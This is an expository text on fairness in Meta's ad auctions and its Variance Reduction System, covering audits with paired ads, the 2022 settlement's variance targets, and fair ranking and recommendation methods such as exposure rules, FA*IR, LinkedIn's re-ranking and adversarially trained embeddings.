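Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, Facebook's owner, Meta, runs an auction among the ads that target that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score rates the ad's text and images. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta's software bid for them, so the bid also comes from Meta, and the advertiser sees none of the three numbers.

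The estimated action rate is an ordinary prediction from a person's features, so Meta could in principle calculate it from a fair representation, Z. That would not be enough to give the ad a balanced audience. Suppose an employer's job ad has a bid of $10 per click and a quality score worth $0.05, and a fair predictor gives every user a 2% chance of clicking. The ad's total value is then $0.25 for everyone. If shops pay more to reach women, the best rival ad might be worth $0.20 for each man and $0.30 for each woman. The job ad would then win only the auctions for men, so its audience would be entirely male even though the predictions have no parity gap.

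In *Algorithmic bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found this kind of competition in a real campaign. They studied an ad for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries. The ad was meant to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click, so a lack of interest did not explain the difference. Other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so software designed to buy the cheapest views bought more views by men.

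The guarantee for fair representations fails here because it requires decisions to depend only on Z, and the winner of an auction also depends on the rival ads. If Meta calculated every ad's total value from the same Z, the winner would depend only on Z, and two groups with the same distribution of Z would see each ad equally often per auction. But a clothing shop could then not use any prediction that depends on sex, and advertisers could not use their own customer lists. The groups would also need the same distribution of Z within each ad's eligible audience, not just among all users. Even then, people who spend more time on the platform would take part in more auctions and see more ads.

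*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2019) shows that a system built from fair components is not necessarily fair, and ad delivery is one of its motivating examples. It also shows that components that look unfair can combine into a fair system. For example, an employer could run one campaign that only men see and another that only women see. Each campaign fails demographic parity by itself, but together they can reach both sexes equally.

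### Audits with paired ads

Outsiders cannot see Meta's bids or predictions, so they test delivery by buying ads. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed the usual method in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They ran several ads at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience, and changed only the content. Because the ads faced the same rivals, the kind of competition Lambrecht and Tucker found could not by itself explain why the ads reached different audiences, so the platform must have treated their content differently.

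In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi company jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

Meta reports the location of the people who see an ad, but not their race. The auditors therefore built their audiences from public voter records in North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They took Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, so each viewer's location indicated their probable race. They then swapped the markets and ran the ads again to check that location was not causing the result.

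A skewed audience could still reflect an accurate prediction. If men click on lumber ads more often, a predictor that ignored this would be less accurate, and parity usually reduces accuracy in this way when base rates differ. An employer might also argue that one group is more likely to be qualified. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested that argument in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing jobs that required similar qualifications but had different existing workforces. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men, while Instacart has a much larger share of women. They found that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed by sex in a way that qualifications could not justify. The same test found no such skew on LinkedIn.

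In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana and colleagues paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for public ones and found that Meta showed the for-profit ads to a relatively larger share of Black users. They say the skew in both studies may violate discrimination law.

A fair representation could reduce the skew measured with paired ads, because that skew comes from the platform's predictions about each ad, but it could do little about the skew that Lambrecht and Tucker found, which comes from other advertisers' bids.

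### Special Ad Audiences

Facebook also ran something close to a field test of fairness through unawareness. Its Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as existing customers, and finds other users who resemble them. Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019 and then offered housing, employment and credit advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audiences. *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022) describes it as an alternative to Lookalike Audiences. It also looked for similar users, but without using certain protected attributes as inputs.

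Both versions were available to advertisers at the same time, so outsiders could give them the same list and compare the results. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* and found that Special Ad Audiences could still reproduce the demographic skew of the original list. Removing the protected attributes did not reliably prevent this.

The reason is the same as with the hypothetical lender's district feature. If a list contains mostly men, the similarity measure picks up whatever else those men have in common, such as the pages they follow and the groups they join. The tool had no step to find and remove these proxies. The audit is therefore good evidence against deleting protected attributes as a fix, but it does not show how well a fair encoder would have worked in the same tool.

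Meta (2023) later acknowledged a similar problem in delivery, noting that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or ZIP code.

### The settlement and its measure of variance

In June 2022 the United States sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also agreed to build a new system to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing ads.

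*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) began operating on American housing ads in January 2023. Meta voluntarily extended it to employment and credit ads that October.

The VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. The eligible audience is every user who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of this audience's ad views, or impressions, over those 30 days, counting ads from every advertiser on Meta.

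Suppose an ad's eligible audience consists of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In the past month, each woman saw 600 ads and each man saw 400. Women then account for 600,000 of the million impressions, so their eligible ratio is 60%, although they are half of the audience. The VRS's target is therefore to deliver 60% of the new ad's impressions to women.

A group's delivery ratio is its share of the new ad's own impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

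variance = ½ × Σ_g | eligible ratio of g − delivery ratio of g |

If 75% of the impressions go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15% of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the target. This "variance" is the statistical distance, not the variance of ordinary statistics, and here it compares two mixes of people instead of two groups' distributions of Z.

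For race, the sum covers four categories: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which calculates a probability for each category from the racial make-up of people with the user's surname and people in the user's ZIP code. Meta assigns a user to the most likely category if its probability is at least 50%.

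### How the VRS changes bids

After an ad has reached enough people, the VRS repeatedly measures its variance and adjusts the bids while the ad runs. A machine learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid for each potential viewer, and a multiplier then changes the bid in the auction formula.

In the job ad example, the ad needs a total value above $0.30 to win an auction for a woman. If the VRS raises the multiplier for women above 1.25, the ad reaches both sexes, because $12.50 × 0.02 + $0.05 = $0.30. The VRS could also lower the multiplier for men below 0.75, which brings the ad's total value for men below the rival's $0.20, so the ad reaches nobody. Either change removes the difference between men and women, and the variance formula does not distinguish between the two changes. A real campaign would fall somewhere between these extremes, since rival bids vary from one auction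 to the next.

This is a correction by feedback, as in the reductions method. In an auction, feedback has an advantage over any representation because it responds to the final audience. If women are underserved because other advertisers outbid the employer, the measured variance will reflect this as clearly as if the click predictor were the cause.

The model that sets the multiplier does not receive anyone's sex or race. Imana and colleagues explain that it receives the latest variance measurement and an embedding that summarises the potential viewer. To steer an ad towards women, it must use patterns in the embedding that are more common among women. Menon and Williamson's best classifier for a lender without group labels uses proxies in the same way. If Meta removed all group information from the embedding, as a fair encoder is designed to do, the model could no longer raise bids for one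 group more than another, and the VRS would not work.

### What the compliance targets require

The settlement requires low variance for only a share of housing ads. Its coverage targets set the minimum share whose variance must be at or below 10% and the minimum share whose variance must be at or below 5%. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets in January 2023 in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months. The table shows the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

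| Measure | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with over 1,000 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target by a few percentage points. Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got identical results. It also tested Meta's calculations on synthetic data, because individual records were not available. In these tests, the measured coverage depended somewhat on the 50% threshold for race, the sampling of the eligible audience, and the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy. Guidehouse judged that none of this changed its finding of compliance.

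The reviewer, Guidehouse, could confirm the arithmetic but had little means of checking the underlying data. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, which runs no test ads, has no privileged access to Meta's internal data and receives no information about costs. The added noise makes an independent check even harder, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it.

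A more basic problem is that an ad can meet the settlement's targets without reaching people equally, because the targets are based on impressions, not people. If 100 men each see a job ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the impressions are split evenly, so the variance is zero when the eligible ratio is 50%.

The 10% threshold is also loose for small groups. If a group accounts for 10% of eligible impressions and the ad reaches none of its members, the variance can be as low as ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, which still passes. For two groups with equal eligible ratios, the threshold allows a 60–40 split, so one group can see the ad 1.5 times as often as the other.

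Coverage counts every ad above the minimum size equally, so an ad with a million impressions matters no more than one with a thousand. Meta could therefore leave its largest ads uncorrected and still comply. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined about 32,900 American political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target of 81% for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the threshold, and the largest 19% of ads in the sample received 78.9% of all impressions. The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size much as political ads do, and it shows what the terms permit, not what Meta did. The researchers recommend separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns.

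Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS considers only sex and race, although the lawsuit also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin. The VRS does not check combinations of attributes either. An ad that reached only Black men and white women, in equal numbers, could have no variance by sex or by race while excluding Black women and white men.

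Ebadolahi also argues that the target should not depend on earlier ad delivery. The eligible ratio does depend on it. In the earlier example, women's target was 60% because they had received 60% of recent impressions. Weighting by impressions makes the target easier to reach because it accounts for how much time each group spends on the platform. But it also gives a group that sees few ads a lower target for the next job or housing ad.

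### Running the same ad with and without the VRS

In an outside evaluation, Imana and colleagues tested the system with real campaigns. The VRS applies to any ad that an advertiser declares as housing, so they ran each ad twice, once with the housing label and once without it. Real housing ads can't run without the label, so they used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to reach mainly Black women and the golf ad mainly white men.

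Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audience for each copy came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with 7,500 people in each combination of two sexes and two races. The researchers tested six ads on two attributes and repeated each test with three audiences, which made 36 pairs. The ads received about 1,500 impressions on average and never fewer than 1,100.

Meta does not publish the eligible ratios needed to calculate the variance, so they estimated these by averaging the delivery ratios of all their ads with the housing label. The estimates were 42% for Black users and 58% for white users, and 45% for men and 55% for women.

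Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the label and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads, so there was less to correct, though the labelled ads had even lower variance in some cases.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the racial result. With 1,500 independent impressions, a group's measured share has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat larger because some people saw an ad more than once.

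The estimated baseline is a weaker point, because measuring the labelled ads against their own average makes their variance look small, whatever Meta's real target is. The researchers could partly check the baseline against the users Meta matched. Meta can show an ad only to people on the list whom it matches to an account, and it matched some groups more often than others. Among the matched users, 43% were Black and 45% were men, almost exactly the estimated ratios. This supports the baseline, although these percentages are shares of people and the true eligible ratio is a share of impressions.

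### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the labelled ads' average reach (the number of different people who saw the ad) was 9.8% lower, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12% higher. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.8% fewer people with a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. The VRS often favours users for whom the ad would otherwise have lost the auction, so it has to bid more for them.

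For the hair product, the researchers also looked at each group's reach. In four of six pairs, both groups saw less of the labelled ad than of the unlabelled one. In a fifth pair, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching increase for the other. The settlement has no rule against this kind of levelling down. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) had predicted the problem in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*. Their simulations showed that a fairness rule for ad delivery can reduce everyone's access unless it also prevents the total number of impressions from falling.

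Several features of the design limit these results. The two copies of each ad went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, but they may therefore have faced different competition. Ali and colleagues' paired ads did not have this problem. The comparison also does not separate the effects of the VRS from those of any other changes that Meta makes to ads with the housing label. All the campaigns were small and short, and the VRS began to take effect only after a few hours, so a month-long campaign might have a different average cost. The direction of the cost result is plausible given how the auction works, but the 12% figure may not apply to a large landlord's campaign.

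### Employment and credit ads

The settlement's targets cover only housing. To test whether the voluntary extension worked equally well, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad with an employment label and with a credit label, using three audiences for each. The last column below gives the distance from their estimated eligible ratio of 42%.

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions to Black users | Racial variance |
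|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

With an employment or credit label, the variance stayed above the 10% threshold in every run and was much closer to the result for an unlabelled ad. The VRS may have had some effect on these ads, but a much smaller one than on housing ads. Meta never published coverage targets for employment and credit, so it did not break a rule. The test used only one ad, chosen because its delivery was expected to be heavily skewed, and other ads might have come closer to the target.

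The difference matters for what to expect of companies without a court order. Meta had the technology and had announced it was using it, but the correction was strong only where a court could enforce it.

### Splitting the budget by group

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler approach. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. They again made 36 comparisons. In the large majority, each group's reach was higher with the split budget, and the cost per person was lower.

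In an ordinary campaign, the platform spends the budget wherever the auction offers the best value, and the VRS then has to counteract this. Splitting the budget by group limits the spending on each group, but the platform can still look for the people within each group who are cheapest to reach and most interested.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. If 1,000 impressions cost $8 for men and $12 for women, then $10 buys 1,250 impressions for men and about 833 for women, a split of 60 to 40. Lambrecht and Tucker described this price difference. To equalize impressions, a platform would have to give campaigns aimed at women more of the budget, and the advertiser or the platform would have to pay for it.

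Most advertisers could not split their budgets this way themselves. They rarely know the race of the people they want to reach, and under Meta's *Special Ad Categories* they cannot choose a gender or set their own bid multipliers for housing, employment or financial ads. Meta could split the budgets for them using its own estimates of race, but it would then be openly assigning money by race and sex, which raises the same legal question as a separate threshold for each group. The VRS aims for a similar result through proxies, without an explicit group label during bidding.

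The researchers present the split budget as a comparison, not a finished solution. Dividing a budget among many combinations of attributes would soon leave each campaign with very little money. But the experiment shows that delivery can be balanced without the VRS's higher costs.

### After the end of court oversight

The U.S. Department of Justice said court oversight and regular reviews would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the VRS running since then.

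Meta has kept its restrictions on targeting. As of May 2026, advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products in the United States could not target people by age, gender or ZIP code or use lookalike audiences, and any location they chose had to cover a radius of at least 15 miles. A month after oversight was due to end, Farah and Jain (2026) announced changes to Meta's advertising software in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*. Under these changes, the ads are still special categories. The announcement does not mention the VRS.

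Those restrictions don't show whether delivery is still being corrected, because Ali and colleagues found skewed audiences when the targeting was neutral. The restrictions may even make delivery more important. Farah and Jain write that Advantage+ Audience is on by default for new campaigns in these categories unless the advertiser restricts the audience. This tool gives Meta's software more freedom to choose the audience. The more an advertiser leaves to the software, the more the final audience depends on the platform's predictions and auctions.

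Outsiders could investigate the question without Meta's cooperation, because the evaluation's method requires only an ordinary advertising account, a public voter list and $20 per ad. If housing labels no longer changed the racial make-up of an ad's audience, that would be strong evidence that Meta had switched the system off or weakened it.

### Where a fair representation might fit

Neither of Meta's two known fairness measures is a fair representation. Special Ad Audiences left out some attributes but did not remove information about them from the rest of the data. The VRS changes bids after measuring the audience, and the public accounts of it by Meta, the Justice Department and the outside evaluators describe no encoder that hides sex or race from later models.

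Much of the research on fair ad delivery also concerns the auction. Imana and colleagues cite Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), who propose constraining the auction to balance an ad's exposure across groups, and Nasr and Tschantz (2020), who propose changing advertisers' bids but not the auction itself. Both proposals act at the point where competing advertisers affect the outcome, and a representation of users cannot act there.

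Meta also has little need to separate the producer from the consumer. It holds the user data, makes the predictions and runs the auction, so it can correct the audience directly.

A tool like Lookalike Audiences is a better fit. Each advertiser brings its own list, so the platform cannot know in advance which tasks the representation will be used for. If the platform measured similarity using only a representation Z with the same distribution in every group, the tool would select the same share of each group, whatever list an advertiser supplied. Sapiezynski and colleagues' audit shows that this guarantee would have addressed a real failure. However, the guarantee would cover only who was eligible to see an ad, and the auction would still determine which of those people saw it.

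## Whether the methods carry over to ranking and recommendation

Like an ad auction, a search engine for recruiters chooses among competitors, but it returns an ordered list. Each candidate who moves up the list pushes another down, whereas a lender can approve everyone above its threshold. Recruiters also look mostly at the top of the list, so a tiny difference in scores can greatly change how many of them notice a candidate.

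### How position magnifies small differences

Exposure is the attention that an item or person receives because of its position in a ranking. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use a standard curve in which position j gets the weight

v_j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, fifth place 0.39 and tenth place 0.29.

Suppose a recruiter's search finds ten candidates. The five from group A have chances of 80%, 79%, 78%, 77% and 76% of suiting the job, and the five from group B have chances of 75% down to 71%. A classifier with a threshold of 50% would accept all ten and have no parity gap. But if the search engine sorts them by score, group A takes the first five places. Average exposure is then 0.59 in group A and 0.32 in group B. Group B's average exposure is 46% lower than group A's, although its average score is only 6% lower.

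Singh and Joachims define a candidate's exposure as

exposure of i = Σ_j P_ij × v_j

where P_ij is the probability that candidate i gets position j. A group's exposure is the average over its members. The simplest rule requires this average to be the same in both groups. A second rule makes exposure proportional to each group's average relevance, and a third does the same for expected clicks. The algorithm finds the probabilities P_ij that give the most useful ranking under the chosen rule, converts them into a mixture of fixed orders, and draws one order for each user.

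If the search engine alternates the groups and starts with group A, group B's exposure is still 20% lower. Tossing a coin to decide which group starts makes their exposure exactly equal on average.

Equal exposure lowers ranking quality only slightly in this example. A common measure of ranking quality, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), multiplies each candidate's relevance by the weight of their position and adds up the results. Alternating with a coin toss lowers DCG by 0.8%. If group B's candidates had chances of only 5% down to 1%, equal exposure would lower DCG by about a fifth. No ranking of all ten candidates could then satisfy the second rule. That rule would require group B to have about 4% of group A's exposure, but even the last five places get more than half as much exposure as the first five.

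All these figures depend on the attention curve. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) notes that items that stand out visually can draw more attention than their position predicts, so a ranking that is fair by these figures may still be unfair in practice.

### Minimum shares at every point in the list

Because a recruiter may stop reading a ranked list after five names or after fifty, *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) requires a minimum number of protected candidates in the first k places, for every k. A statistical test sets the minimum. If a fair coin decided whether each place went to a protected candidate, the first four places would contain none about 6% of the time. Such a list therefore fails when the target share is 50% and the significance level is 10%. The test also requires at least two protected candidates in the first seven places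 and three in the first nine. Testing at every k would reject too many fair lists, so the full method uses a stricter significance level for each test, which lowers some of these minimums.

The algorithm picks the best remaining candidate for each place unless the minimum requires someone from the protected group. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a tighter rule that LinkedIn adopted. If a group's target share is p, the first k places should include at least pk of its members, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. The table applies these rules to the ten candidates, with a target of 50% and without the correction for repeated tests.

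| Rule | Order of groups | Group B's exposure compared with A's | Loss of DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by score | AAAAABBBBB | 46% lower | None |
| Zehlike and colleagues' minimum | AAABAABBBB | 42% lower | 0.03% |
| LinkedIn's minimum and maximum | ABABABABAB | 20% lower | 0.4% |
| Equal exposure | ABABABABAB or BABABABABA | Equal on average | 0.8% |

A list can also satisfy an exposure rule and fail a prefix rule. In a search for economists on XING, a German job site, Zehlike and colleagues found one woman in the top ten, in first place. On the curve above, her exposure was two and a half times the men's average. Yet with a target of 40%, the list fails their test, which requires a second woman by the ninth place.

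*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) studies prefix rules that set minimum and maximum shares, including how to find the fair ranking closest to a given one.

### Pairwise fairness

Neither kind of rule checks whether users wanted the low-ranked items. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares pairs of items in which a user clicked one and not the other. Pairwise fairness requires the clicked item to outrank the unclicked one equally often, whichever group the clicked item belongs to. Groups are compared using clicked items that users engaged with equally, for example by reading for the same time, so that clickbait doesn't count as a success.

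The stricter version uses only pairs with one item from each group. Suppose the order is A₁, A₂, A₃, B₁, B₂, B₃ and the user clicks B₁. B₁ outranks two of the other five items but none of the three from group A.

Like equal opportunity, this criterion depends on recorded outcomes, and a perfect ranker meets it. Calibration by group does not ensure it. A ranker that gives every item its group's average score is calibrated here too, but it ranks every item in one group above every item in the other. If class-conditional invariance held for each search, it would ensure the basic version, because clicked items would have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so would unclicked ones.

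### What a fair representation can promise in a ranking

Marginal invariance partly carries over to rankings. If scores depend only on Z, and Z has the same distribution in both groups among the candidates for each search, members of both groups are equally likely to take any given place. Exposure is therefore equal on average over many searches, but not in each list. With five candidates from each group, about 2% of lists would have nobody from group B in the first four places.

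As with an ad's eligible audience, a match between groups across the whole database is not enough, because the recruiter's search terms select candidates using the original data.

Most trials of fair representations in recommenders aim to protect the users who receive the lists, not the people or items in them. The representation is a user embedding, calculated from what someone has watched, heard or written. If the list depended only on an embedding with no information about gender, men and women would get the same mix of recommendations. But many recommenders leave out items that the user has already chosen, so their lists also depend on information outside the embedding.

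### Offline tests of fair embeddings

Tests on stored data give good evidence that adversarial training makes gender harder to recover from user embeddings, but less evidence that the recommendations improve. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) added an adversary to a variational autoencoder that recommends films or music, then froze the recommender and trained a new probe to recover gender. NDCG in the table is the DCG of the top ten items as a share of the best possible DCG.

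| | Films, ordinary | Films, with adversary | Music, ordinary | Music, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's balanced accuracy | 70.7% | 57.2% | 71.7% | 60.9% |
| Parity gap that the probe proves possible | 41 points | 14 points | 43 points | 22 points |
| NDCG | 0.621 | 0.593 | 0.211 | 0.206 |

The adversary may not have caused the drop in ranking quality. Ganhör and colleagues kept the version that hid gender best, which usually came at the end of training, when the model had begun to overfit. At the end of its training, the ordinary recommender scored 0.591 on films and 0.206 on music, almost the same as the adversarial one. The fresh probes were consistently better at detecting gender than the training adversary, as Elazar and Goldberg had found with text. The study did not measure how much men's and women's recommendations differed.

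Later work has extended the approach. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) removes several protected attributes at once, and *FedAU2* (2025) uses an adversary in federated recommenders, which train without collecting users' data in one place.

An embedding can also hide gender because it contains nothing useful. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) plots film viewers' embeddings in two dimensions. Random embeddings showed no separation by gender, but they captured no preferences. The paper's method formed clear clusters of similar viewers, in which the genders overlapped more than with a rival method. Such a plot is weaker evidence than a probe, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separable in the full embedding.

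### Job recommendations and the pay gap

Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, measured salary, an outcome that matters more directly to people. They had 12 million job advertisements and about 900,000 anonymised CVs from a Dutch recruitment company, and inferred each person's gender from their first name. They represented each text by the average of its word embeddings, then applied Edwards and Storkey's adversarial method while training the network to predict which industries a person was interested in. To test this, they matched each of 10,000 CVs to the closest of 23,501 vacancies and compared the salaries.

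| | Original embeddings | Gendered words replaced | Adversarial embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting gender | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Mean pay gap, per year | €1,680 | €1,900 | €180 |
| Median pay gap, per hour | €0.22 | €0.67 | €0.33 |
| True positive rate for industry | 37% | 38% | 21% |

Replacing words such as "she" and "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the probe's accuracy, which is further evidence against fairness through unawareness. The adversarial method cut the mean pay gap by 89%, leaving a difference that was not statistically significant, but the median gap widened slightly. Much information about gender also remained, and the probe could predict gender with 82% accuracy. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, another consumer could still build a rule with a parity gap of more than 60 points.

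Rus and colleagues had no data on whether the recommended jobs suited people, which is a serious limitation because matching CVs to vacancies at random would also close the pay gap. The fall in the true positive rate suggests that the embeddings lost useful information about careers. Overall accuracy for industry fell only from 90% to 89%, but most people are not interested in most industries, so a model can score well by usually predicting "no". Average pay rose for both sexes, which Rus and colleagues count as a benefit, though it helps only people who could get the better-paid jobs.

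### Testing the list as well as the embedding

Probing an embedding is an indirect way to test recommendations. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) also tried to predict users' gender and age from the 40 items recommended to each user. One test used a neural network. A simpler one calculated the share of each item's interactions that came from the minority group, then took the median over the list. They compared several recommenders on film data and many synthetic datasets.

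Training for fair representations made recommendations more similar across groups, but the amount of information about the group in the embedding Z poorly predicted which recommender had the more similar lists. A list calculated only from Z cannot contain more information about the group than Z does, but it may contain much less, depending on the rest of the model. Organizations should therefore test the embeddings if they share them, or the lists if those are all they show people.

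*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested recommenders built on large language models by changing one protected attribute of a user at a time and measuring how far the recommendations moved. Many lists changed substantially, and changing race had the largest effect. Models that matched users' preferences well could still be very sensitive to these changes. Shifts in a model's internal representations did not always match shifts in its output, so *Fair on the Surface?* recommends checking both.

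Some researchers now enforce fairness without changing the embedding. *FAIDER* (2026) applies its fairness constraint, or a softer penalty, when a language model picks the items. In its experiments the model chooses from a supplied set of candidates, and none lets the model propose items freely.

### Live tests at LinkedIn and Google

Live tests provide stronger evidence than tests on stored data because real users respond to the new ranking. Two large companies have published live tests, but neither used a fair representation.

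LinkedIn re-ranks candidates after its model has scored them. For each recruiter's search, it sets each gender's target share to that gender's share of the members who match the search criteria. Geyik and colleagues equate this with equal opportunity, assuming that everyone who matches is qualified and that the criteria are fair.

In 2018 LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw the re-ranked lists and the rest saw the original order.

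| Measure | Original order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Shortfall of the less represented gender in the top 100 | About 23% | About 1% |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | Within 1% of the original |
| Messages with a positive reply | – | Within 1% of the original |

The shortfall is relative to the target share and comes from an average that LinkedIn reported on a logarithmic scale. Neither change in messages was statistically significant. LinkedIn then applied the re-ranking to all recruiters worldwide.

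The experiment is good evidence that the change did not harm LinkedIn's business during those three weeks, but weaker evidence that it helped candidates. The algorithm enforces representative lists directly, so the rise to 95% mainly confirms that it works as designed. The published results do not include messages by gender or the number of people hired.

Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking because it works with any scoring model and LinkedIn can apply it after other business rules, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. A correction inside the model could lose its effect when such rules change the list. They also found re-ranking easier than removing bias from the data or during training, partly because proxies change as the features and models do. But re-ranking requires having each candidate's gender on hand when the recruiter searches.

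Google could not re-rank in this way, because it knew the group of only a small percentage of items. Beutel and colleagues instead added a penalty while training the ranking model of a large recommender already in use. For pairs of clicked and unclicked items, the penalty grows with the correlation between the clicked item's group and how far the model scores that item above the unclicked one. The protected group made up about 0.2% of all items.

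To measure preferences without favouring items that already ranked high, the researchers showed some users two random relevant items in second and third place, in random order. They trained the penalty on half of the resulting pairs and tested the model on the other half. In comparisons between groups, the original model ranked clicked items correctly 35.6% more often when they came from outside the protected group. The penalty reduced this advantage to 2.6%. Part of the reduction came from levelling down, because accuracy fell for items outside the protected group.

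Overall engagement did not change noticeably in most of the live experiments. But the group was so small that even a large effect on its items would barely change the total. The test still shows that a company can narrow a ranking gap in a working system without knowing most items' groups.

### Whether fair rankings change whom people hire

A higher ranking helps a candidate only if employers act on it. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju tested this in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) with 1,079 American online workers acting as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates based on real profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and the participant chose four people in order of preference.

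Participants saw the lists in TaskRabbit's order, in random order, or in an order produced by the algorithm LinkedIn uses, with a target of 42% women. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to women, which would have been 30% if people had chosen at random.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit's order | Random | Fair | All four choices: TaskRabbit's order | Random | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
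| Moving help | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order mainly affected first choices, where women gained between 7 and 17 points, compared with 2 to 5 points over all four choices. Random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices for every job, so much of the benefit came from undoing TaskRabbit's order rather than from the fairness rule. When Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders on the profiles, the fair order also helped men, who were then the minority.

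Giving women equal exposure did not ensure that participants chose them as often as men. In one set of candidates, TaskRabbit had placed the three women eighth, ninth and tenth. The fair order moved them to second, fourth and sixth, which gave them slightly more exposure than the average man by Singh and Joachims's exposure curve. The women still received only 9% of first choices for moving help, 16% for event staffing and 18% for shopping. Participants favoured experience, and none of these women had completed a task on the site, whereas three of the seven men had.

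Sühr and colleagues found that participants chose fewer women for moving help than for event staffing, even after accounting for the candidates' records and positions in the ranking. A ranking can bring a candidate to an employer's attention, but it doesn't remove the employer's own preferences. Some participants wrote that they deliberately balanced their choices, or favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another.

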